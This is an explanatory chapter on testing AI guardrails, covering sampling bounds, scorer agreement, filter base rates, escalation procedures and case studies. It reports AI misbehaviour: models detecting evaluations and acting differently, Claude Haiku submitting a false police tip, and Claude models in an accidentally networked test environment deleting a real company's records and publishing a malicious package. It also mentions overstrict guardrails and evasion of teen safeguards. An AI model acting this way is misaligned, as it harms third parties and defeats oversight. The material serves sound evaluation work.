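AI models usually choose their words partly at random, so the assistant may decline a question one day and answer it the next. Suppose the assistant gives a dose one time in ten when asked a particular question. Five runs would have only a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of revealing this at least once, and twenty runs would have an 88% chance. Each run should start a new conversation so that one reply cannot influence the next.

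A tester who asks each question several times can report either the share of replies that gave a dose or the share of questions that got a dose at least once. The second figure tends to rise with the number of repeats, so readers need that number to interpret it.

Next, the scorers need a written definition of failure. "Gives a dose", for example, doesn't settle whether an assistant fails when it points a parent to the line of the leaflet for children of 19 kilos. The definition can affect the result more than the system being tested does. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, but only about 36% contained a factual error.

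Pharmacists are the natural choice to score the replies for the chain, but scoring 2,500 would take them days. Testers therefore often have another AI model score most of the replies using the written definition, while people check a sample. The check has to measure more than how often two scorers agree, because when failures are rare, two careless scorers who pass nearly everything will almost always agree.

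Suppose two pharmacists score the same 200 replies. Both find a dose in 6 and none in 184, and they disagree about the other 10, with each marking 5 that the other passed. They agree on 95% of the replies. But each marked only 11 replies as failures, and two people doing that at random would agree 89.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa is a common measure that takes account of this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.950 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896) ≈ 0.52

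A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. With a kappa of 0.52, the pharmacists should review the ten disputed replies together and rewrite the definition before scoring anything else.

Agreement also does not make a scorer right. If 10 of 1,000 replies contain a dose, a scoring model that finds 8 of them but wrongly marks 2% of the other 990, or about 20, will report 28 failures, a rate of 2.8% instead of 1%. A pharmacist who rereads those 28 will remove the false ones but will not see the two doses that the model missed, so the sample for checking must include replies that the model passed. Wang and colleagues found 98.7% agreement between their automatic scoring and human readers over 1,280 answers. For most of their tests, though, they reread only answers that the program had marked as wrong or could not interpret, which was a good way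 to find correct answers marked as wrong but a poor way to find errors that the program had accepted.

### How much a clean test allows

Suppose the assistant declines all 300 dosage questions. The natural reading is that it never gives a dose, but a system that fails occasionally can also pass 300 tests. If its true failure rate is p, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the highest failure rate at which a clean result would still have a 5% chance of happening, and the tester finds it by solving

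(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With n = 300, the bound is 1%. As a check, a system that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 tests with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%.

So the chain can tell its customers that the rate is probably below 1%. If 100 people a month ask for a personal dose, about one of them would still get it each month at a rate of 1%. The tester needs 3,000 clean tests to bring the bound down to one in 1,000, and 30,000 to bring it down to one in 10,000, so behavioural testing for rare and serious events quickly exceeds the budget.

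The bound also depends on two assumptions that testers often break. The first is that the tests are independent. Sending 60 questions five times each produces 300 replies, but if the assistant handles a question in much the same way every time, those replies contain little more information than 60 would, and the bound is closer to 3/60, or 5%. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by using questions rather than individual runs as the unit for their consistency margins of error. The second assumption is that the tester drew the inputs at random from all those the bound is meant to cover. If every question was in English, 300 tests without a failure set no limit on the failure rate in Polish.

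When a test does find failures, the report should give a range around the failure rate. For 12 failures in 400 independent tests, the rate is 3% and a standard 95% interval (Wilson's) runs from 1.7% to 5.2%. If the chain's limit is 2%, the tester cannot say with confidence whether the assistant meets it, and should either report that or send more questions. This interval covers only random variation from sampling, not errors caused by unreliable scorers or by testing on the wrong surface.

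### Why most of a good filter's flags can be wrong

Testers measure the share of harmful messages a filter catches and the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags. Suppose the harmful messages are requests for a personal dose, and the chain's input filter catches 95% of them and flags 1% of all other messages. Suppose also that the assistant receives 100,000 messages in a month, of which 100 are harmful.

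| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful messages | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,094 flags, 95 (8.7%) are correct. The pharmacists would open about 36 alerts a day and find a real request for a dose in three of them. Harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate on harmless messages produces more flags than all the harmful messages together.

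A test can hide this completely. If the tester uses 500 harmful and 500 harmless messages, the same filter flags 475 of the harmful ones and 5 of the harmless ones, so 99% of its flags are correct. This figure differs from the earlier one only because the mix of messages is different. The tester's report should therefore give the two error rates separately and calculate the share of correct flags from the chain's actual traffic.

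Reducing wrong flags from 1% to 0.1% of harmless messages would leave about 100 wrong flags, and 49% of all flags would then be correct. But raising the threshold to do this would probably let more dosage questions through. Whether it is acceptable for 8.7% of flags to be correct depends on how much work each alert creates for the pharmacists and how much harm a missed dosage question could do to a customer. If the filter's supplier promises a rate of 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 harmless messages with no wrong flags to support that promise.

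### AIDX's test of a SEEK job-matching system

Much of this work is preparation, as a 2026 test of a hiring tool from Singapore shows. The testing company AIDX Tech examined a feature of JobStreet, a jobs website in the SEEK group. It did so in a sandbox (a controlled setting for trying out tests of AI products) supported by the AI Verify Foundation. When a jobseeker opens an advertisement, the feature compares it with the person's profile, explains how well the two match and suggests how to stand out. AIDX tested for invented facts, unsuitable content, leaked data, bias and weakness against hostile inputs.

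AIDX used no real jobseekers' data. It had a language model write about 30 candidate profiles for each of three industries, checked them by hand, and had SEEK pair them with real job advertisements from early April 2026. To test whether the feature invented facts, AIDX prepared 100 candidate profiles and 900 reworded versions. It then split each of the feature's explanations into separate claims and checked them against the profile, so an explanation with five claims was scored out of five. A scoring model also compared the explanations for reworded versions of the same profile, since new wording alone should not change a candidate's suitability.

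The reworded versions test consistency well, but they are not equivalent to 1,000 separate candidates. If the feature had invented nothing in any of the 1,000 cases, a bound of 3/1,000 would have been too optimistic, because versions of one candidate probably succeed or fail together.

To test for bias, AIDX changed one characteristic at a time and kept the rest of the profile the same. If the explanation got worse when only the candidate's race changed, race was presumably the cause. AIDX generated about 5,000 profiles, varying race, gender and sexuality, language, the prestige of past employers, and education. It did not vary age, religion, nationality, marital status or disability, so the test could not detect bias based on those characteristics. To test hostile inputs, it tried ten types of ways to get past the guardrails, but it used only one candidate profile for each input, so it is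 unknown whether a different profile would have changed the outcome.

SEEK built a separate environment that copied its live conditions, ran the tests there, and sent AIDX the results as data files. This protected users, but AIDX had to rely on SEEK to copy the settings correctly and return every result. The work took 40 days of AIDX's time and 4 of SEEK's. AIDX spent 10 of its days understanding the application and its input format, 15 building the test data, and 10 analysing the results and drafting a report.

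The two companies published the design and the lessons they drew, but no failure rates, so a jobseeker cannot tell from the published material how often the feature invents something. One lesson useful to other testers is that overly strict guardrails made the feature passive and less helpful. AIDX also warned that a crash or a timeout can look like a successful guardrail, since in both cases the harmful reply never arrives. Counting every missing reply as a successful block would therefore inflate the score of a system that often crashes or times out.

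### The 2026 test of seven chatbots on voting questions

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a much larger test and published its numbers. The firm Dewey Digital put questions about 63 close races to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) covers 151,872 answers.

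The testers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. This is a sensible way for an outsider without logs to find out what people ask, although people may write longer questions to a chatbot than to a search engine. The questions covered candidates, policies, likely winners and voting rules. From September, the testers also asked four of the questions in Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas.

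In a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The testers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. The two figures again differ because they define failure differently, and the smaller one is closer to a measure of harm. By the broader definition, a third of Claude's answers about how to vote failed, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Gardner's announcement does not give the size of the October sample. With 500 independent answers, the margin around 13.9% would be about 3 points either way, and with 5,000 it would be about 1 point. The margin cannot be worked out from the 151,872 answers in the full collection, because many of them reply to the same few kinds of question and so are not independent.

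NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reported that Anthropic, which makes Claude, thought some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the company's developer interface. The testers replied that the web version had given comparable results. The average gap of 3.4 points that Wang and colleagues found is far too small to explain an error rate of one in three, but their largest gap, 28.4 points, would explain most of it. Publishing the answers from both versions to the same questions on the same days would settle the dispute. Without that, the testers' reply makes Anthropic's explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

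The Spanish results show how hard it can be to tell a guardrail from a fault. According to Gardner, 32% of answers to the Spanish voting questions were a refusal, an error or blank, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A refusal that sends the voter to an election office may be a guardrail working well, but an error message doesn't help the voter. Because the figure combines these outcomes, it doesn't show why Spanish speakers get fewer answers.

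The testers also found a problem they had not been looking for. On 20 October a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted to fabricating survey data. The testers had kept every answer, so they could search for the firm's name. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) reports that 869 answers quoted a Wedgewood poll, including 298 from Copilot and 13 from Gemini. The numbers had reached the chatbots through websites that collect polls. No scorer could have marked these answers as wrong in August, when Wedgewood's polls looked genuine. Keeping the raw answers takes little effort, and it also lets a later tester put the same questions to a new version and compare the results.

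*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a test of a different election task, in which The Washington Post asked six chatbots for guides to the ballot at addresses in every US county. In 48% of the more than 3,000 guides, the chatbots failed to say which congressional district the address was in. The threefold difference between the two tests doesn't show that chatbots got worse, because listing every race at an address is harder than giving a registration deadline, and leaving something out is a different failure from getting it wrong.

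### Models that recognise a test

All of these methods assume that the system behaves in a test as it does with customers. A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently, and most current models can often tell. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use.

Li and colleagues scored each model by how likely it was to rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families the newest model always did best. Companies have since released stronger models, which can probably do this at least as well. But the researchers asked the models directly, and a model that can sort transcripts on request may never consider whether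 it is being tested while helping someone with a prescription. The experiment also did not measure whether recognising a test changed a model's behaviour.

The evidence on that point is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots on hazardous tasks. Where the models' written reasoning was available, it suggested that they suspected a test in 19% of single-reply episodes and in 6% of those where the model controlled the robot step by step. Two scoring models from different families gave similar rates (kappa 0.85 to 0.92). Most of the episodes with signs of suspicion came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of them and in 39% of its other episodes. The two other models with public weights also acted unsafely less often when they showed signs of suspicion.

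If suspicion caused the difference, tests would underestimate how often these models act unsafely in real use. But a crudely staged hazard might both give away the test and be easier to notice, so the comparison cannot show whether suspicion was the cause. In one episode, the model described the scene in its reasoning as a simulated test in which refusing might be the correct behaviour, then carried out the unsafe instruction anyway.

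Experiments that change the reasoning directly are better at isolating a cause. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several. In one, adding or removing remarks about being in a test changed how often models took covert actions. In another, on reasoning models with public weights, adding or removing such remarks had at most small effects on the models' answers. Both experiments concern suspicions that the model writes down. The paper also cites evidence that knowledge about tests, picked up in training, may make models behave more safely even when their reasoning doesn't mention it. A tester who only reads the reasoning would miss that effect.

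Training can also make test results harder to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training against covert behaviour made it rarer but also made the models more aware of their situation, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from models recognising the tests. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

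Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need access like that of employees, rather than just a finished model shortly before release, partly because models can recognise when they are being tested. Apollo would be one of the organisations to benefit from such access, but the argument is reasonable when applied to developers. It is harder to apply to a pharmacy chain that rents a model, because the chain cannot give assessors access to the model's internals.

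The tester could make the test harder to recognise by sending real customers' messages, with names removed and mistakes intact, from ordinary accounts at ordinary hours. The tester could also score a random sample of real conversations by the same definition and compare the two rates. If the assistant gave a dose in 1% of the test conversations and 5% of the real ones, the tester would have good reason to doubt the 1%, though the customers might have asked harder questions.

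## Testing an escalation procedure from alert to human action

A tester can send the pharmacy chain's input filter 500 messages in an afternoon and get a score for each one. Testing an escalation procedure is much slower because it involves software, staff and sometimes outside parties. After the filter blocks a message, the gateway has to send an alert, a phone has to receive it, and a pharmacist who may be serving someone has to open it, understand it and act. For an overdose, the ambulance service has to act as well. A tester in the chat window sees only the fixed text with the telephone number, which would look the same if the alert went to a pharmacist who no longer works there.

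Trials also use up people's time. After three odd alerts in one morning, a pharmacist will probably guess that a test is under way.

Suppose the chain has closed the gap that the design review found, so that a message about an overdose raises an alert even if the customer doesn't ask about a dose. The woman who has swallowed a whole packet of painkillers is then a serious case, one where somebody at the chain needs to act quickly.

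### The links between an alert and an action

An assessor can divide the procedure into six links and ask of each what the documents show and what a test could measure.

| Link | At the pharmacy chain | What a document can show | What a test can measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | A filter flags the message | The threshold and the list of triggers | The share of serious messages flagged |
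| Routing | The gateway alerts the pharmacist on duty | The rota and the backup contact | Whether the alert reaches the right phone, and how fast |
| Human review | The pharmacist opens the alert and reads the conversation | The ten-minute limit | The time until somebody opens it |
| Decision | The pharmacist judges how much danger the customer is in | The criteria and the training records | How often an independent pharmacist agrees |
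| Action | The pharmacist contacts the customer or an ambulance | The instructions and who has authority | Whether the customer hears from a person, and when |
| Record | The pharmacist notes what happened | The form and how long the chain keeps it | Whether the note matches what the tester saw |

The record does nothing for the woman with the painkillers, but without it nobody can later check what happened to her.

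Suppose the filters flag 90% of serious cases, pharmacists review 80% of the flagged cases in time, and they handle 90% of the reviewed cases correctly. The share of serious cases that the chain handles is then

0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.648

or about 65%. Out of 100 serious cases, the filters flag 90, pharmacists review 72 of those in time, and about 65 customers get the right response. The other 35 don't, although no single link does worse than 80%.

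The calculation also helps the chain decide what to fix. Raising detection from 90% to 95% would bring the total to 68%, while raising timely review from 80% to 95% would bring it to 77% and might need only a second person on the rota.

Each percentage has to describe the serious cases that got through the previous link, because an average over all alerts can mislead. For example, if pharmacists open 95% of daytime alerts in time but only 50% of night-time ones, and two thirds of all alerts arrive by day, the average is 80%. But if half of the serious cases happen at night, the rate for serious cases is 72.5%, and the chain handles 59% of them, not the 65% calculated from the average.

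The chain's documents name its links but give none of these percentages, and the written procedure would read the same if the chain handled 25% of serious cases. Assessors can get the percentages only by observing the chain in operation.

### Planted cases

The most direct method is to plant cases, which are made-up serious messages that the tester sends through the live product with the operator's agreement. The staff on duty don't know which alerts are tests. At the pharmacy chain, the chief pharmacist and one member of the digital team might hold the list of messages and times.

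The agreement should set a maximum number of planted cases per shift and the point at which each one stops. The tester can give their own desk number as the contact in each case and, when the pharmacist calls, say straight away that it is a test. No planted case should reach the ambulance service, so the chief pharmacist has to watch the alerts at the planned times and step in before anyone calls an ambulance. If a real emergency arrives at the same time, the chief pharmacist cancels the test.

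Staff should know that planted cases will come at some point in the quarter. This is fairer to them but may also make them more vigilant than usual. The tester can check for this by comparing how fast staff opened planted alerts with how fast they opened real ones in the months before.

Suppose the tester plants 40 cases over two months. The filters miss 4, and pharmacists open 7 too late and mishandle 3, which leaves 26 (65%) handled correctly and on time. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 78%, so the chain shouldn't rely heavily on the exact figure. It can immediately use the list of where the other 14 cases failed, especially if most of the late ones came on the same shift.

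As in a filter test, some of the messages should be harmless, such as a nursing student's question about overdoses for an exam.

The tester should time each case from the customer's message to the action that helps the customer. Suppose a message arrives at 22:14, a pharmacist opens the alert at 22:21 and rings the customer at 22:31. The chain has met its ten-minute limit, but the customer has waited 17 minutes. The share of cases within the limit and the longest wait are more useful to report than the average. If nine customers wait 4 minutes each and the tenth waits three hours, the average is almost 22 minutes, although nobody's wait was close to that.

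### Past alerts, walkthroughs and bad nights

Planted cases are few and artificial, so the assessor should also draw a random sample of past alerts, as an auditor would for a Type 2 report. For each alert, a second pharmacist reads the conversation without knowing what the first one decided, and writes down what the right response would have been. The assessor then compares the two pharmacists' decisions. The sample should include nights and weekends, and the assessor should look for alerts that somebody opened and closed within a couple of seconds. Checking for these quick closures is especially important because most alerts can be false even when the filter is good.

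Past alerts don't include the serious messages that the filters missed, and a random sample of the conversations that raised no alert will rarely include them either. If one in 2,000 of these conversations contains a missed overdose, a random sample of 300 has an 86% chance of containing none. For rare emergencies, planting test cases is the practical way to measure detection.

A walkthrough is better at finding actions that are impossible. The assessor sits beside a pharmacist, opens an old alert about an overdose and asks what happens next. The pharmacist might point out that the website doesn't ask customers for a name or phone number, so the only way to reach the customer is through a chat window she may have closed. An assessor who had only read the instruction to "contact the customer" could easily have assumed it was possible.

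Night shifts need their own planted cases, including one just after a handover. Heavy load is easier to simulate on a private copy of the system, with volunteers standing in for the pharmacists. Suppose one pharmacist can handle ten alerts an hour and twelve arrive. After five hours, ten alerts are waiting, and a new one will take an hour to reach. If the software shows alerts in order of arrival, an overdose alert could wait that hour behind minor questions about cough syrup. A test with 30 alerts at once would show whether the software puts serious ones first.

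Outside parties, such as emergency services, are the hardest to include in a test. An assessor can check that the emergency number in the procedure works and read the records of real referrals, but cannot call out an ambulance to time its response.

### The October 2026 test of ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns for children's online safety, tested an escalation procedure of this kind from the outside in 2026. OpenAI had announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August. ChatGPT applies this set of filters, prompts, settings and interface features to accounts that belong, or seem to belong, to users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promised stronger protections by default, help with learning, and safety notifications to parents "in limited high-risk situations".

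Parents receive these notifications only if they have linked their account to their child's. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) had described the steps a year earlier. Software looks for signs that a teen may be thinking of self-harm, and a small team of trained people reviews the conversation. If they see acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and push alert. NBC Palm Springs (2026) reported that OpenAI said in August it would add alerts about eating disorders in the coming weeks.

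The fullest account of the test is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), which Common Sense Media's research arm published on 7 October. The testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the new mode launched (13 July to 17 August) and half afterwards (25 August to 28 September). They ran the same prompts in both periods to see what the mode had changed. They registered most accounts with ages from 13 to 17, linked some to a parent's account, and mostly kept the default settings.

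| Safeguard | What OpenAI announced | What the testers found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parent alerts | Notifications to linked parents in limited high-risk situations | None on more than a dozen new accounts; four on two accounts in use for weeks |
| Crisis support | Protections in areas such as self-harm and eating disorders | A hotline, professional or other medical resource in 74% of the replies that needed one, against 77% before the launch |
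| Study Mode and Study Hours | Guiding questions, at times that a parent can set | A "Show me the answer" option in 43% of replies on one account and 90% on another; teens could leave the mode easily |
| Homework reminders | Redirection for teens who try to shortcut an assignment | Reminders in 91% of runs, but ChatGPT completed all 80 assignments |
| Break reminders | Encouragement to step away | Two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts |
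| Quiet Hours | Times when the teen cannot use ChatGPT | The app shut down as promised, but testers found a way round it |
| Limits on role-play and friendship | No romantic language and no suggestion of feelings | Firm refusals of explicit sexual role-play; some violent scenes continued, and replies still sounded like a friend's |
| Age prediction | Teen mode for anyone the system estimates to be under 18 | No switch on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds, after about 1,000 prompts over seven days |

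Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. After the launch, the share of replies to those 201 that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and from 88% to 77% for prompts about suicide and self-harm. The share that told the teen to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The clinicians judged much of the content sound, and in some areas better than before. With 201 prompts in each round, the margin of error on a change is roughly 8 or 9 points, so the drop in replies naming a hotline is probably real, but the fall from 77% to 74% could easily be chance.

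The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not have caused the difference. It also did not calculate how closely its scorers agreed.

To find out what triggers a parent alert, the testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent's account before the first message. They played four invented teenagers: a 14-year-old with suicidal thoughts, a 13-year-old who self-harmed, and a 17-year-old and a 16-year-old with different eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all included explicit disclosures. No parent account received an alert, either within OpenAI's stated target of one hour or afterwards.

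The four alerts came from the main round of crisis prompts. Before the launch, one linked account received 990 prompts over several weeks, and the psychiatrists thought 541 of them warranted a crisis resource. Its parent account got two alerts, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure. After the launch, another account received 450 prompts, 251 of which warranted a resource, and its parent account got two alerts, each within an hour of testing on that subject. Neither later alert gave the time of the conversation, which makes it harder for a parent to know what to do.

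The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on weeks of sensitive conversations, not on how serious a single disclosure is. OpenAI offered a different explanation, telling ABC News that "the bulk of their testing may have begun and concluded" before the parental controls became active (*Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). When it reviewed a draft, the company had told the institute that alerts become possible only about three hours after linking. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* currently gives the delay as "up to a few hours" and adds that the alerts are not real-time monitoring.

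The testers then checked their accounts and found they had linked some less than three hours earlier and others before that. Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, told NPR (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026) that several accounts produced no alerts even after the activation period had passed.

OpenAI's objection weakens the institute's explanation. The accounts that produced alerts had weeks of sensitive history, but their links were also weeks old, so the test can't separate their effects. A better test would link new accounts a day in advance, leave half of them without sensitive history, and then use the same disclosures in every account.

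But the objection doesn't explain why there were no alerts for the accounts that had been linked long enough. The institute doesn't say how many there were. If there were six, and they behaved independently, the 95% upper bound on the chance of an alert would be 39%. The result is therefore compatible with alerts that work some of the time, but even a 39% chance would be too low for a parent to rely on. The delay is also a weakness, since a parent who links the accounts during a bad evening may get no alert that night.

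When no alert arrives, testers also can't tell which step failed. The software may have missed the disclosure, or a reviewer may have read it and decided that it was staged or not acute. OpenAI could find out from its own logs. If it had agreed to planted cases, with one employee holding the list, the two sides could have settled the three-hour question before publication. The testers would also have known that the eating-disorder alerts went live on 10 September. Any eating-disorder conversation in the two weeks before that could not have triggered one.

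*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI also confirmed that it deliberately lets teens leave Study Mode during Study Hours, a choice it made after advice from education experts and teens. The institute notes that OpenAI's help page describes the feature accurately. The testers therefore found a safeguard that works as designed but is weaker than many parents would expect. OpenAI said that its age prediction system can take up to two weeks and applies some extra protections in the meantime. The testers stopped after seven days, so their result doesn't show that the system would have failed given the full two weeks.

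OpenAI also said that its larger-scale data showed more hotline resources reaching users under 18 during the period. This and the institute's drop from 33% to 23% could both be true, because the institute measured replies to a fixed set of prompts, while the number of hotlines that real users see also rises when more of them write about a crisis.

Two smaller findings concern the later steps of the procedure. On a linked account with alerts switched on, ChatGPT told a supposed 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact the parents, which is misleading if OpenAI's staff might. In another conversation, a tester described signs of psychosis, then claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT said it had removed the disclosures from its memory. OpenAI may still have kept them in its logs, but an assessor would want to know whether such a request also removes them from what a reviewer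 sees.

The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s and asked OpenAI to keep teens off it until independent tests show that the safeguards work. ABC News notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies it evaluates. The institute says OpenAI had no say over the findings, and the verdict does not appear to favour the company.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

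Escalation also has to work when the AI system itself does something wrong. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site for tips about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude filled in the site's tip form and indicated that it might have information about one of the cases.

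The police learned of the tip on 7 October, 81 days after the event, when Anthropic told them. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them. They called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (2026).

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action, one of which is Claude submitting sensitive forms it should not have. It describes the cases Anthropic has found as minimal in impact and much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents the company disclosed earlier. That seems fair for a police tip that was marked as spam and that no detective read. But the police site's spam label was not a safeguard Anthropic could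 have relied on when Claude submitted the form. If a detective had spent a week on the tip, Anthropic's warning would have come far too late.

An assessor would split the 81 days into the time Anthropic took to notice the tip and the time it then took to tell the police. Slow detection calls for better monitoring, while slow reporting may need only a named employee and a deadline. The assessor could measure detection time by having a model submit a harmless form on a website set up for the test, then timing how long the company's monitoring takes to pick it up.

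### Utah's prescribing pilot

Some operators plan to reduce human review over time. A Utah-approved pilot that began on 5 October 2026 lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

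The physician can stop a bad prescription only in the first stage. From the 101st patient on, treatment may have started before a physician reads the decision, and after the 500th, a physician may never read it.

Starting with close review and relaxing it as evidence accumulates is sensible, but 100 patients are not much evidence. If the physicians found nothing wrong in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 without an error, it could be as high as about 0.6%. These figures assume that the physicians catch every mistake, which the state could check by planting a few unsuitable prescriptions among those awaiting approval.

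The weekly sample's chance of catching an error depends on its size. Suppose the system issues 200 prescriptions in a week, 2 of them are wrong, and a physician checks 20 at random. The sample has about a 19% chance of including at least one of the wrong ones. That may be enough for mild acne creams, where a mistake will usually mean irritated skin, but it would be a weak check on a drug that can do serious harm in a week.

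## Why a guardrail that is sound on paper can fail in use

Suppose a design reviewer finds nothing wrong with the pharmacy assistant's output filter, but a tester then finds that 30 of the assistant's 400 replies give a personal dose. Both may have done their work properly. The pharmacy chain needs to know why the results differ, because the repair depends on the cause. For example, if the filter was never switched on, buying a better one would waste money.

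### Five causes of the gap

Sometimes nobody has switched the guardrail on. Suppose the output filter has a trial mode that scores replies and logs the scores but blocks nothing. The chain's digital team used this mode for two weeks before the launch to see how many replies the filter would have blocked, then forgot to turn on blocking. The design document describes the filter and its threshold correctly, but the log contains replies that scored above the threshold and still went to customers. A single test that should certainly trigger a block would also reveal the mistake.

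A guardrail can also run with the wrong settings. For example, the chain's policy is that the input filter blocks at 80%, but an engineer types 80 into a field that takes a number between 0 and 1. No message can score 80, so the filter never blocks anything. A reviewer who has only the policy will miss this, and one who has the exported settings may need the supplier's manual to recognise the 80 as an error. A reviewer would more easily notice that the filter had blocked nothing for a month.

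Other guardrails work but cover only some routes into the system. In May the chain puts the assistant on its telephone line, and a contractor connects the line directly to the rented model, with the system prompt but without the filters. The website still works as documented. To find the gap, an assessor can compare the gateway's log with the developer's bill. If the gateway handled 100,000 messages in June and the developer charged for 112,000, about 12,000 probably bypassed the gateway. A tester could instead send the same ten questions through every route.

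Two guardrails that each work alone can fail when used together. Suppose a privacy filter replaces every number in a message with crosses, so that telephone and prescription numbers don't reach the developer, and an overdose filter runs next. A customer writes that she has taken 16 tablets, but the second filter receives "I have taken XX tablets", which could just as well mean two. Each filter passes its own test. A diagram showing the order in which the filters run should make a reviewer suspicious, and the reviewer could confirm the problem by checking a log of the text the second filter received or by testing the whole system with both filters on.

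Finally, a guardrail may depend on a model that does not follow its instructions reliably. The assistant might decline to name a dose when a customer first asks, then name one when he asks again after twenty messages about other things. The system prompt is the same in both cases, so reviewing documents will not reveal the failure. Finding it requires repeated tests, some of them in long conversations.

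An assessor with access to the logs can often separate these causes by looking up each failed reply. If the output filter recorded no score, the reply never passed through it, which suggests that the filter is missing or doesn't cover that route. If the score was above the intended threshold and the reply still went out, the settings are probably wrong. A score below the threshold means that the filter scored the text too low, or that another guardrail changed the text first. The 30 failures might turn out to be 18 unscored replies from the telephone line and 12 low scores on the website, which would need different repairs. Without logs, outsiders have to guess, as the testers of ChatGPT for Teens did when no parent alert arrived.

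### Four incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

Several of these causes occurred together in capture-the-flag exercises that Anthropic ran on its own models. In these exercises, a model gets a fictional scenario and has to find a piece of secret information on another machine. The exercises measure how good a model is at hacking, so Anthropic ran the models without the cyber safeguards that come with its released products. This was safe only if the models could not reach real systems.

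Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes test machines that were meant to be isolated but had a live internet connection. Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environments, had misunderstood each other, and neither knew that the connection was open. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and set no limits on where they could search.

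Four Claude models gained access to real outside systems over seven runs. Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target, which had nearly the same name, then downloaded the real company's user data and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. The library removed it within the hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it.

Anthropic began looking for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found three incidents. It found a fourth, from January, while collecting transcripts for METR in August. The first search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

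On 9 September, Anthropic published an assessment of how the models had treated signs that the systems were real. Researchers took each output Mythos 5 had received during its run and showed it on its own to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model's written reasoning clearly identified the output as evidence of a real system for only 1% of its actions. It described the output as part of the simulation for 72% and did not address the question for 27%.

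Stronger evidence that the system was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did. Researchers added such evidence and reran the model from just before it committed to publishing the package. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of them. The only addition that stopped it from publishing by the original route in every rerun was a line stating explicitly that it had reached a live machine on the public internet. Even with that line, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

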